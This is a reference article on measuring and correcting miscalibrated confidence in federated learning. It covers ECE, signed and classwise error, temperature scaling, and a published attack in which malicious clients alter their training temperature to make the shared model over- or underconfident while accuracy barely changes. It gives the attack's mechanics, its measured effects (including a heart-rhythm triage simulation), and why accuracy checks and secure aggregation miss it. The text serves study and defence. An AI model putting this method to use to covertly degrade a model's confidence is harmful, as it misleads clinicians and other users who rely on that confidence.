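# Detecting and correcting miscalibrated confidence in federated models

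## Confidence in federated models and how it is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a shared model on its own records and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines the clients' models. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. A federated classifier outputs a predicted class and a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1. Other software often acts on that number. For instance, a heart monitor may forward only its low-confidence readings to a doctor.

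Such a rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Federated training can produce a miscalibrated model unintentionally, mostly because clients hold different kinds of data. Clients can also deliberately make the shared model over- or underconfident by changing one number in their local training, the softmax temperature, which barely affects accuracy. Detecting or correcting either problem requires measuring calibration first.

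### One round of training, and one prediction

The standard combining rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each of these clients runs gradient descent on its own data for a while and returns its new weights wₖ. The server then averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples nₖ out of a total n:

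w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

The result is the new global model, and the next round starts from it. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two neural networks produced a useless model when the two had started from different random weights. When both started from the same weights and trained on different small samples of handwritten digits, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. In FedAvg, the models averaged in each round also start from the same weights.

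In a small example, two clients hold 300 and 100 photos, and the model classifies each photo as a cat, dog or fox. For one photo, the first client's updated model gives logits (raw class scores) of 2.4, 1 and 0, and the second client's gives 0.8, 1 and 0. The model is a single linear layer, so averaging the weights also averages the logits, which isn't necessarily true in a deep network. The server counts the first client three times as heavily as the second, so the global model's logits are 2, 1 and 0.

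The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is "cat", and the confidence is the largest probability, 0.67.

### Measures of calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, for every value p, the predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. (Some federated papers, among them *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021), use "calibration" for adjusting a classifier to raise its accuracy, which is a different thing.)

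No finite test set contains enough predictions at each exact value of p to check this. The usual way round the problem is to sort the n test predictions into M bins by confidence and compare, in each bin Bₘ, the share of correct answers acc(Bₘ) with the mean confidence conf(Bₘ). Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the absolute gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

ECE gives the size of the problem without its direction. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, therefore also report a signed calibration error, which keeps the sign of each gap:

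signed error = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))

A negative value means over-confidence and a positive one under-confidence.

The signed error is simpler than it looks. Multiply out the first term: |Bₘ| times acc(Bₘ) is just the number of correct answers in the bin, so the sum over bins, divided by n, is the overall accuracy. In the same way the second term adds up to the mean confidence over the whole test set. Hence

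signed error = accuracy − mean confidence

and the bins drop out altogether. The notation in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) makes the same point compactly. For each prediction let Z be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, minus its confidence. ECE averages the absolute value of the mean of Z in each bin, and without the absolute value only the overall mean of Z remains.

The signed error is simple, but it lets errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose half of the predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. Confidence is off by ten points in each half, so ECE is 0.10. But accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.75, so the signed error is zero. The absolute value of the signed error never exceeds ECE, and the two are equal only when no two bins err in opposite directions.

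Lee and colleagues' runs without any manipulation show that honest training has no fixed direction of error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, their federated model was right 36.2% of the time, with an ECE of 15.6 points and a signed error of −15.6. Its mean confidence must have been about 52%, and practically all of the error was over-confidence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the signed error was +3.1 points and the ECE was 3.1, so that model was slightly under-confident. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, the signed error averaged −0.8 points over five runs, with a spread of about one point. A check that treats a signed error of zero as normal would misjudge two of these three models.

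For two-class problems, *V-ECE* (2026) measures both the size and the direction of the calibration error by splitting it into an over-confident part and an under-confident part, each at least zero. Their sum is the ordinary error, and the under-confident part minus the over-confident part is the signed error. The two parts distinguish a model whose large errors cancel in the signed error from a model with no calibration error.

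ECE computed on pooled data can also miss errors that cancel out between clients. Suppose two hospitals contribute equally to a bin with confidence 0.8, and the model is right on 70% of the first hospital's cases there and 90% of the second's. The pooled accuracy is 80%, so the bin shows no gap. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *FedCal*, distinguish local calibration error, measured on one client's own distribution, from global calibration error, measured on the population as a whole. In a small MNIST experiment with five clients, they found that uneven data raised the error and made it differ widely from client to client. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem when clients train small sets of add-on weights for a large pretrained model, because averaging those weights can smooth out a raised ECE and conceal miscalibration in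 particular domains.

ECE also looks only at the predicted class. In the cat example it would use the 0.67 and ignore the 0.24 and 0.09. Classwise calibration error, which Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, proposed, bins the predicted probabilities of each of the K classes separately. It compares the mean probability for class k in each bin with how often class k actually occurs there:

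classwise error = (1 / K) · Σₖ Σₘ (|Bₖₘ| / n) · |freqₖ(Bₖₘ) − meanₖ(Bₖₘ)|

Kull and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network whose confidence was close to calibrated after a standard correction still gave systematically wrong probabilities for single classes, too high for one class and too low for another. Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-Hoc Calibration*, argue that the classwise measure suits federated multi-class problems better, whereas Peng and colleagues report ECE. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025), which studies a model that links images and text, reports ECE and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, and results in one measure cannot be converted into another.

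All the binned measures share a weakness that Kull and colleagues point out: a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is almost perfectly calibrated. It is also useless. A sensible evaluation therefore includes a measure that rewards being informative as well, and the common choice is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1 / n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the true class of example i. If the photo above does show a cat, it costs 0.41. If it shows a fox, it costs 2.41. In expectation only the true class probabilities minimise NLL, which makes it suitable for fitting a repair and not only for judging one.

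### The four classical repairs

Recalibration uses labelled examples held out from training to fit a map from a trained network's outputs to better calibrated probabilities, without changing the network. Four methods are common in the literature.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. A T above one flattens the probabilities and a T below one sharpens them. In the example, T = 2 turns the logits into 1, 0.5 and 0 and the confidence into 0.51, while T = 0.5 raises it to 0.87. The defender chooses the T that minimises NLL on the held-out set:

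T = argmin −(1 / n) · Σᵢ log softmax(zᵢ / T) at the true class yᵢ

The prediction stays "cat" in each case because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order, and so does the softmax. Accuracy therefore cannot change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that any other linear rescaling of the logits will change the predicted class for some inputs.

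Mattei and Loureiro also show that fitting T is easy, because the objective is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum if the held-out set contains at least one misclassified example. If it contains none, the objective keeps improving as T falls towards zero, which pushes confidence towards 100%. A very small held-out set can lack errors by chance, and fitting T then makes over-confidence worse. They suggest either forbidding T below one or applying mild smoothing. The first remedy prevents the correction of an under-confident model, which needs a T below one.

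An alternative, expectation consistency, chooses the temperature T so that mean confidence equals accuracy. This sets the signed error to zero, but confidence may still be too high in some bins and too low in others.

Platt scaling is older and was designed for two-class problems. It feeds the model's score z into a logistic curve, σ(az + b), and fits a and b by minimising NLL. Matrix scaling, its most general extension to many classes, gives each class its own combination of all the logits, so it requires 10,100 parameters for 100 classes.

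Isotonic regression assumes only that the new probability never decreases as the old one rises, and fits a step function between them by minimising squared error. Histogram binning is cruder. It fixes the bins in advance and replaces every score in a bin with the observed frequency there. For more than two classes, both methods calibrate each class against the rest and rescale the results to add up to one, which can change the predicted class.

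Guo and colleagues compared all of these methods on centrally trained networks. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 held-out images, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling, 2.7% with histogram binning and 5.0% with isotonic regression. Matrix scaling overfitted and raised ECE to 25.5%, although Kull and colleagues later made it competitive by adding a suitable penalty on its parameters. When Guo and colleagues allowed a separate factor for every class, the fitted factors were nearly equal. Ordinary over-confidence was therefore close to a single error of scale, and one factor could correct most of it. Temperature scaling cannot make different corrections for different classes, because it applies the same factor to all of them.

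### Uneven clients and the missing held-out set

Guo and colleagues assumed that training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. Data from federated clients violate this assumption because one person photographs cats and another photographs food, and some people take far more pictures than others. Most work on federated calibration studies label skew, a restricted form of this heterogeneity in which clients differ in how often each class occurs, but the images within a class follow the same distribution on every client.

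Researchers simulate uneven client data by splitting an ordinary dataset in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter α controls how uneven the split is. With a very large α, all clients have the same mix of classes, and as α approaches zero, each client holds a single class. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew a class mix for each of 100 clients and gave every client 500 CIFAR-10 images. In the most skewed settings, plain FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy, against 86.0% for ordinary central training. Changing the server's update rule raised FedAvg's accuracy to 76.9%.

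Values of α are not always comparable across papers. For each class, Lee and colleagues draw the share that goes to each of 50 clients, so their clients also differ in how much data they have. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the ten classes, so their α = 1 gives class mixes about as skewed as α = 0.1 in Lee and colleagues' scheme.

The server cannot inspect the clients' data to see how uneven they are, and often it cannot inspect their individual updates either, because updates can leak private information. In a keyboard model, the non-zero entries can reveal which words a user typed. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing each one. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts.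 If two clients hold 5 and 7, work modulo 100 and share the mask 40, they send 45 and 67. Each message alone looks random, but the sum is 112, which is 12 modulo 100, the true total. Further layers of secret sharing let the server recover the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out.

FedAvg needs only such sums, because each client can send its update multiplied by nₖ, together with nₖ itself. This is a considerable loss for a defender, who can no longer compare one client's update with another's. The masks also do not verify the content of a message. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol, and use the masks to protect them from a server that tries to inspect their updates.

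The server can always examine the global model if it has labelled examples that resemble the clients' data. Benchmark experiments have such examples because they reserve a test set before splitting the data among clients, but deployed systems often lack them. McMahan and colleagues recommend federated learning for cases where public data is a poor substitute for the clients' own, such as chat messages, which differ from Wikipedia text, and personal photos, which differ from those on Flickr. Collecting a representative sample would mean asking clients for the records that federated learning is meant to leave with them, so Peng and colleagues consider a comprehensive global validation set impractical.

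Clients do have labelled examples. Maddock and colleagues have each client set aside part of its own data for calibration, and federated versions of the classical recalibration methods use such local sets. But each set is small and reflects the client's own mix of classes, and the server has to rely on the client's report of what it contains.

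## What a temperature manipulation does to a model's confidence

In its training loss, a client divides its logits by a training temperature τ. This is normally one, but the client can set it to any number without telling the server. In a temperature manipulation, a minority of malicious clients train with a different value. When everyone then uses the global model at temperature one, its confidence shifts but its accuracy barely changes.

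Lee and colleagues described this attack in February 2026. They assume an attacker who controls training on fewer than half of the clients and has no influence over the server or the other clients. Even this much control can be hard to get. On a phone, for example, the attacker may first have to break the device's own protections.

### From training temperature to confidence

Training with τ above one raises a model's confidence, whereas dividing a finished model's logits by a number above one lowers it. In the cat photo example, suppose that the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 fit a client's data best. An honest client reaches them with logits of 2, 1 and 0. A client with τ = 2 needs logits of 4, 2 and 0, because its loss halves them before the softmax. At temperature one, those larger logits give "cat" a probability of 0.87. With τ = 0.5, the client needs logits of only 1, 0.5 and 0,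 which give "cat" a probability of 0.51 at temperature one. The order of the classes is the same in all three cases, so accuracy can stay the same.

Lee and colleagues explain the same effect through gradients. The gradient shrinks as the scaled probability approaches the label. With a low τ, this happens early, so the logits stop growing while they are still small. With a high τ, the gradient stays large for longer, so the logits keep growing.

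Averaging dilutes the effect. Suppose the model is linear, as in the earlier example, and that three honest clients and one malicious client hold equal amounts of data. With τ = 5, the malicious client's logits are 10, 5 and 0, the average is 4, 2 and 0, and the confidence is 0.87. With τ = 0.2, the average is 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and the confidence is 0.61. Lowering τ further would change little, since the confidence would still be 0.59 if the malicious client's logits were all zero. Raising τ further can bring the confidence as close to 1 as the malicious client likes.

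The example indicates the direction of the shift but not its size, because real networks are not linear and clients train for only a few steps per round. One fitted temperature would undo the damage exactly in the example, but it may not in a deep network, where the distortion can differ from input to input.

### The measured shift

Lee and colleagues simulated 50 clients, 13 of them malicious, with moderately uneven data (α = 1). In each of 100 rounds, the server picked five clients at random, and each took five training steps. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer network for CIFAR-100, and repeated every setting with five random seeds. Some of the averages are below, with calibration errors in percentage points.

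| Dataset | τ of malicious clients | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 91.40 | 5.29 | +5.28 |
| MNIST | 1 (honest) | 91.57 | 3.11 | +3.06 |
| MNIST | 2 | 91.46 | 0.85 | −0.56 |
| MNIST | 5 | 91.09 | 5.02 | −5.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 68.27 | 7.72 | +7.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 (honest) | 68.55 | 1.56 | −0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 67.63 | 13.46 | −13.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 35.63 | 7.93 | −7.93 |
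| CIFAR-100 | 1 (honest) | 36.24 | 15.59 | −15.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 37.57 | 38.19 | −38.18 |

On CIFAR-10, τ = 5 raised ECE from 1.56 to 13.46 points and made the model over-confident. With τ = 0.2, the model became under-confident, with an ECE of 7.72. Accuracy stayed within about one point of the honest run in both cases, so tracking only accuracy on the server would be unlikely to reveal the manipulation. On CIFAR-100, τ = 5 raised ECE from 15.59 to 38.19, while accuracy went up slightly. That model's mean confidence was about 76%, but its accuracy was 38%.

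The CIFAR-100 figure looks much worse than the others partly because the model is so inaccurate. Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so over-confidence cannot exceed one minus accuracy. That maximum is about 9 points on MNIST, 32 on CIFAR-10 and 62 on CIFAR-100. At τ = 5, over-confidence was between 40% and just over 60% of the maximum on all three datasets, and the honest CIFAR-100 model was already at a quarter of its maximum.

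The results also varied between runs, so an attacker who picks a τ cannot be sure of the outcome. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of ECE was 3.1 points at τ = 5 and 4.3 points at τ = 0.2. Some of this variation may come from the draw of clients. With 13 malicious clients among 50, a draw of five includes no malicious clients about 20% of the time and a malicious majority about 10% of the time. CIFAR-100 at τ = 0.2 was the least stable setting. Its signed error averaged −2.9 points with a standard deviation of 13.9, and in one run that Lee and colleagues plot, the model ended 22.3 points under-confident.

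More malicious clients produce a larger shift. When Lee and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%, the signed error already differed from the honest run at 10%, and at 40% it had moved by about 18 or 19 points in either direction, while accuracy stayed nearly flat. They also varied how unevenly the data was split, from α = 0.1 to nearly identical data across clients. The manipulation pushed confidence in the same direction each time, but severe unevenness also moved the honest model's signed error, which makes it harder to say what value is normal.

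All of these experiments are simulations with small models and short training. A hundred rounds of five local steps is only 500 consecutive steps, and 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is far below what a deployed classifier would need. The experiments establish that the effect exists and its direction, but its size in a large model after long training is still unknown. Lee and colleagues also tested the manipulation against several defences, and none reliably removed it.

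### When the calibration error falls

In two rows of the table, malicious clients reduced ECE, from 3.11 to 0.85 points on MNIST with τ = 2 and from 15.59 to 7.93 points on CIFAR-100 with τ = 0.25. In both cases, their manipulation happened to counteract the calibration error that honest training had already produced.

Lee and colleagues caution that the MNIST result reflects a change of direction, not a guaranteed gain in reliability. But these models were better calibrated on the test data, and for CIFAR-100 the negative log-likelihood also improved, from 2.71 to 2.61. The manipulation would not harm a user of such a model, at least on average.

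A server that raises an alarm when ECE rises would miss both cases. The signed error moved by 3.6 points on MNIST and 7.7 on CIFAR-100, but the server could detect this shift only if it knew what the error would have been after honest training, and it has no honest run to compare with.

The same thing happens in attacks on language models. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies the confidence that these models state in words or numbers. Attacks that lowered the stated confidence of Meta's Llama-3 70B could appear to reduce its ECE, probably because the model was over-confident before the attack.

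### A heart-rhythm triage simulation

Calibration error in percentage points is a poor measure of practical harm, which depends on how people use the confidence. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a small federated classifier on the MIT-BIH database of heart-rhythm recordings for 20 rounds, with a quarter of the clients malicious. (They report 10 clients in the text but 20 in the table of settings.) They simulated a clinic in which a clinician checks every prediction whose confidence is below a threshold.

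At a threshold of 0.9, 250 of the honestly trained model's wrong predictions went unchecked. With τ = 5 the number was 1,812, about seven times as many, because the over-confident model gave more wrong predictions a confidence above the threshold. With τ = 0.2, clinicians had to check 8,465 predictions that were already right, up from 1,647.

Lee and colleagues call the unchecked errors "missed critical cases", which is too strong. The count includes every wrong prediction that skipped the check, and some of these may be harmless beats that the model labelled as abnormal. The comparison also keeps the threshold at 0.9 regardless of the model's confidence. Over-confidence seems more dangerous than under-confidence, because a clinic would probably investigate a fivefold increase in its workload but could easily mistake a fall in the number of checks for good news.

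In a second simulation, they fine-tuned DETR, an object detector, on street scenes. DETR makes 100 guesses per image and gives each one a probability of containing no object. The software discards a guess when that probability is too high. At the same cut-off, training with τ = 0.2 produced many false boxes, and τ = 5 removed almost all boxes, including those around real objects. Because the cut-off determines what the system detects, the harm goes beyond misleading confidence. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 with τ = 0.5 and got repetitive, partly garbled text, but they show only one example.

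### Attacks that alter the input

Most earlier work on attacking confidence changes a model's inputs at prediction time, not the model itself. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) repeatedly make a small change to an image, query the model, and keep the change if the predicted class is the same and the confidence has moved in the intended direction. Under-confidence attacks on a ResNet took a median of about 43 queries per image.

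That network classified 88.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, with an ECE of 5.2 points. The under-confidence attack raised ECE to 54.0 points. The over-confidence attack raised it to 12.4, about the most that over-confidence can produce at 88.1% accuracy. A third attack, which requires knowing the true labels, lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, and it raised ECE to 60.6. A training temperature doesn't offer comparable control over individual predictions because it tends to shift confidence in all of them in the same direction.

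Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, applied the idea to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network partly by their neighbours. Their attacker adds or removes one node's links while keeping its predicted class the same, as a fraudster might do by making transactions with trusted accounts. They tested the over-confidence attack on four datasets with five recalibration methods each. ECE rose in 13 of the 20 combinations and fell in six, so a successful attack can lower the error here too. Dang and colleagues also derive a formula in which over-confidence attacks do more damage to more accurate models. That cannot hold for ECE as usually defined, because a model with 100% confidence in every prediction has an ECE of one minus its accuracy.

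A prediction-time attack needs access to each input it targets. Lee and colleagues point out that a malicious client in a federated system lacks this access to other people's phones or hospitals. Sensor noise or image compression can also spoil a carefully computed change to an input. A training-time manipulation alters the weights, so it reaches every user and every input. It is also easier to detect in one respect, because ordinary labelled examples can reveal the shift in confidence. A prediction-time attack leaves the model unchanged, so testing on clean data won't reveal it.

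Defences against one kind of attack may therefore not help against the other. For example, *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step towards certifying how much small changes to medical images can worsen a classifier's calibration. Such a certificate covers only how a finished model responds to altered inputs, so it cannot show whether malicious clients took part in the training.

Attacks during training also exist outside federated learning. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), the attacker is the model's owner, who trains it to be unsure about a chosen group of inputs and can then turn people away while appearing cautious. Accuracy stays high in this attack too. Lee and colleagues' manipulation is cruder because it shifts confidence on all inputs, and they leave versions aimed at single classes to future work.

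### Honest reasons for an unusual temperature

Some clients may train with τ below one because it helps. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Local Training in Federated Learning via Temperature Scaling*, proposed this as a way to speed up federated training on uneven data. (Kichang Lee is the first author of both this paper and the one on manipulation.) In their method the server sets one low temperature for all clients. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is

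(1/τ) · (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of class i at temperature τ, and yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. A low τ makes the first factor larger, so the model learns more from each example that it still gets wrong.

A low temperature sped up training considerably in some settings. On handwritten characters from different writers, training with τ = 0.05 reached a target accuracy in 22 rounds, compared with 132 for ordinary training. On unevenly split CIFAR-10, it took 106 rounds instead of 251, and final accuracy rose from 41.3% to 44.7%. On CIFAR-100, τ = 0.25 helped, but τ = 0.05 slowed training. When all clients had the same mix of classes, a low temperature brought no clear gain, and τ = 0.05 cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 54.7% to 47.6%.

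Lee, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and loss but not calibration. If the mechanism described above carries over, a model trained this way and then used at temperature one should tend to be under-confident, even without a malicious client. As future work, they suggest giving each client its own temperature, with lower values for slow devices. Differences in τ between clients would be normal in such a system.

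An unusual τ is therefore not proof of malice, though an innocent explanation is more plausible for low values than for high ones. In these experiments, τ = 2 and τ = 4 slowed training on all three datasets, so a client that wants to train faster has no reason to choose them. High temperatures have an established use in distillation, where one model learns from the softened outputs of another, but a client that trains on ordinary labels has no such need. The server does not observe τ and would have to infer it from the client's weights, which secure aggregation also hides.

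## Theory: when a fitted temperature can undo the manipulation

If all clients train with the same τ and reach the minimum of their loss, a single fitted temperature T undoes the manipulation exactly. If only a minority of clients do this, the distortion can differ between easy and hard inputs, in which case no single T corrects both.

### When every client trains at τ

The training loss depends on the logits only through z/τ, so at its minimum the logits are τ times those of honest training, as in the cat example. Dividing them by T = τ restores the honest logits, and the same T works for every input.

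The defender doesn't need to know τ, because fitting T on enough held-out data will correct for it. If τ is 5 and the honest model would have needed a temperature of 1.5, the fitted T is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, which corrects both errors. The fitted value alone doesn't show how much of the correction was due to the manipulation.

Real training can come fairly close to this. In *Temperature check* (2020), Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at many temperatures. In nearly all of them, z/τ ended up at a similar size on the training set, although test accuracy varied considerably. Setting T = τ should therefore roughly restore the scale of an honest model's logits, but not necessarily its predictions. *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) also describes logits growing with temperature in translation models.

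Both papers raise τ for legitimate reasons. Agarwala and colleagues increased the accuracy of a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large image collection, from 76.5% to 77.4% with a τ of about 3.3. A high τ on ordinary labels can therefore also be legitimate, even though it slowed training in Lee, Zhang and colleagues' federated experiments.

### When only some clients train at τ

The following idealised calculation is this reference's own and not a published result. The problem has two classes and one logit z, and the model gives the first class probability σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. An input belongs to the first class with true probability q. All clients see such inputs equally often, and a share a of the clients trains with τ.

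An honest client's average gradient is σ(z) − q, and a manipulated client's is (1/τ) · (σ(z/τ) − q). The attacker in Lee and colleagues' paper also multiplies its learning rate by τ, which cancels the factor 1/τ and keeps its updates about as large as an honest client's. If clients take only a few small steps per round, the global logit settles where the two pulls balance:

(1 − a) · σ(z) + a · σ(z/τ) = q

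The table gives the solutions for a = 0.25. The last column applies when the defender fits one T for each value of τ, using a held-out set with equal numbers of both kinds of input.

| τ | True probability q | Logit z | Confidence | T this input needs | Confidence after the fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.89 | 0.869 | 1.36 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 7.02 | 0.999 | 2.38 | 0.971 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.735 | 0.74 | 0.774 |
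| 0.2 | 0.95 | 2.64 | 0.933 | 0.90 | 0.960 |

With τ = 5, the harder input (q = 0.80) needs a T of 1.36 and the easier one (q = 0.95) needs 2.38. The values differ because the honest clients' term cannot exceed 0.75. For q = 0.80, a moderate logit balances the equation, and even an infinite τ would raise the confidence only to 0.90. For any q above 0.875, the logit has to grow roughly in proportion to τ so that σ(z/τ) is well above one half. Across all inputs, the T needed ranges from 1.25 for the most uncertain to nearly 5 for the almost certain.

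Minimising NLL gives a compromise temperature of about 1.99, which lowers ECE only from 5.9 to 5.0 points. The harder inputs go from 6.9 points over-confident to 7.9 points under-confident, so the repair leaves them slightly worse calibrated than the manipulation did.

Expectation consistency, a different fitting rule that matches mean confidence to accuracy, helps a little. It gives a T of about 1.62 and an ECE of 3.7 points, with the model over-confident on the easier inputs and under-confident on the harder ones by the same amount. ECE is lowest, at about 2.2 points, when T = 1.36. This temperature corrects the model's confidence on the harder inputs but leaves it 4.4 points too high on the easier ones.

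The compromise also depends on the mix of inputs in the held-out set. The likelihood fit gives a T of about 1.47 if 90% of the inputs are the harder kind, and 2.33 if 90% are the easier kind. A defender whose held-out set is harder or easier than the users' inputs will therefore choose the wrong T, even if the labels are correct and the set is very large.

The under-confident shift is smaller and easier to repair. With τ = 0.2, a fitted T of about 0.83 reduces ECE from 4.1 points to 1.8. For these two inputs, σ(z/τ) is already close to 1, so lowering τ further would hardly change the result. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, τ = 5 also shifted confidence more than τ = 0.2 did on all three datasets.

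A very low τ causes a different problem for uncertain inputs. As τ approaches zero, the logit approaches zero for every input with q between 0.375 and 0.625. The model then gives all of these inputs a confidence of 50%, and correcting its outputs later cannot recover the differences between them.

These results depend on the attacker's learning rate. If the attacker leaves it unchanged, the factor 1/τ weakens a client with τ = 5 and strengthens a client with τ = 0.2. ECE before any repair is then 1.7 points for τ = 5 and 13.4 points for τ = 0.2, so under-confidence becomes the larger problem.

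Whether a fitted temperature can undo the manipulation also depends on how long clients train between averages. In the earlier averaging example, each client finished training before the server combined the models, so the global logits were 1 − a + aτ times the honest ones. With a = 0.25 and τ = 5, that factor is exactly 2, and T = 2 would restore the honest logits on every input. The clients in Lee and colleagues' simulations took only five steps per round, which is closer to the case the balance equation describes. Neither calculation describes a deep network exactly.

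### When the assumptions fail

Both the exact inversion and the balance equation assume that the logit of each input can be set independently. In a real network all inputs share the same weights, so a training step that raises the logits of one input also changes those of others. The distortion therefore depends on the architecture and the data, and no simple formula gives the T that an input needs.

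The assumption that training reaches a minimum can fail in two ways. First, training may stop too early. While the logits are still close to zero, σ(z) and σ(z/τ) are both close to one half, so the attacker's update is nearly the same as an honest one. If the server stopped training then and divided the logits by T = τ, it would make a nearly honest model badly under-confident. Second, a network that can classify every training example correctly has no minimum to reach. Agarwala and colleagues point out that its logits grow indefinitely, so their size depends on when training stops.

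A penalty on the weights gives the loss a minimum, but it also changes the factor by which training at τ rescales the logits. Agarwala and colleagues derive the end point of training for a network that is almost linear in its weights, with a penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values. If the penalty is strong enough to keep the logits near zero, the logits are proportional to 1/τ. Training at τ = 5 then gives logits a fifth as large as honest training does, which is the reverse of the usual effect. This case is extreme, since even the honest model would give all classes nearly equal probabilities, but it is still a reason to fit T on data rather than set it to a suspected value of τ.

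The third assumption is that all clients have the same data. Suppose the malicious clients hold all the fox photos and the honest clients hold everything else. Then only the malicious clients set the logits for foxes. Those logits need T = τ if training reaches the minimum, while the logits for other photos need a T close to one. More generally, the share a depends on the input instead of being the same across the whole federation.

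Uneven data can also harm calibration without an attacker. Peng and colleagues prove that, for some training problems with a strongly convex loss, the global calibration error after R rounds is at least of the order

√(G/2) / (μR²)

where G limits how far any client's class frequencies may diverge from the overall ones, and μ measures the curvature of the loss. They present this as an asymptotic lower bound on the error. But it shrinks with the square of the number of rounds, so it does not show that the error persists in long training. It also concerns the uncorrected model and leaves open how much of the error a fitted temperature could remove.

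### Limits of one temperature without an attacker

Even a very simple honest model can need more than a change of scale. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, analyse two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different variances. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its correct recalibration is

σ(az² + bz + c)

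where z is the classifier's logit, and a, b and c depend on the two distributions. Temperature scaling can adjust only b. If the variances are equal, the squared term vanishes, but the constant c can remain. In Berta and colleagues' experiments with two classes, the quadratic correction outperformed both temperature and Platt scaling.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove a stronger negative result in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. They consider k classes arranged in pairs, where the two classes in each pair share some inputs. For a shared input, the correct probability of each class is one half. A network that fits its training labels perfectly instead assigns a probability close to one to whichever class a nearby training example has.

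Raising T makes such a prediction less certain, but it spreads the probability over all k classes, not just the two plausible ones. With 100 classes, complete flattening gives each class 1%, whereas the correct prediction gives the two plausible classes 50% each. Chidambaram and Ge find that even when the defender chooses T knowing the true probabilities, an error remains that grows with the overlap and with the logarithm of k. With many classes, the repaired model is asymptotically no better than random guessing.

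The proof applies only to models that fit their training data perfectly and whose logits change little near most training points. It still shows that more held-out data cannot always fix temperature scaling. Chidambaram and Ge also prove that changing the training can avoid the problem for some of these distributions, using a variant of Mixup that trains on blends of several examples and their labels. In their experiments on image datasets with added wrong labels, ordinary Mixup, which blends two examples at a time, also did much better than standard training.

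Temperature scaling is also harder when data come from several domains, as in a federation, where each hospital or phone can be a domain. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one T to pooled data and measured ECE in each domain. On microscope images of cells from different experiments, the fitted T reduced the average ECE of a 50-layer network from 26.2% to 9.8%. On landmark photos, where every client was a domain, it reduced the average only from 12.6% to 11.6%.

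Their own method lets T vary with the input. It first fits a temperature Tₖ in each domain k, then uses linear regression to predict Tₖ from the network's features for an image, so a new image gets its own temperature without a domain label. This reduced the average ECE to 2.9% for the cells and 9.9% for the landmarks. On cell experiments not used for fitting, ECE was 5.3%, compared with 13.8% for the pooled temperature.

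Yu and colleagues also derive a condition for such transfer. Their bound on the error in an unseen domain adds up four things:

- a weighted average of the errors in the known domains
- half the distance between the unseen domain's inputs and the closest mixture of the known ones
- the smallest error that any single correction could achieve on both that mixture and the unseen domain
- a sampling term that shrinks with more data

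A correction that works in every known domain should therefore also work for a new hospital whose patients resemble a mixture of those at existing hospitals, but the bound guarantees little for a hospital unlike any of them.

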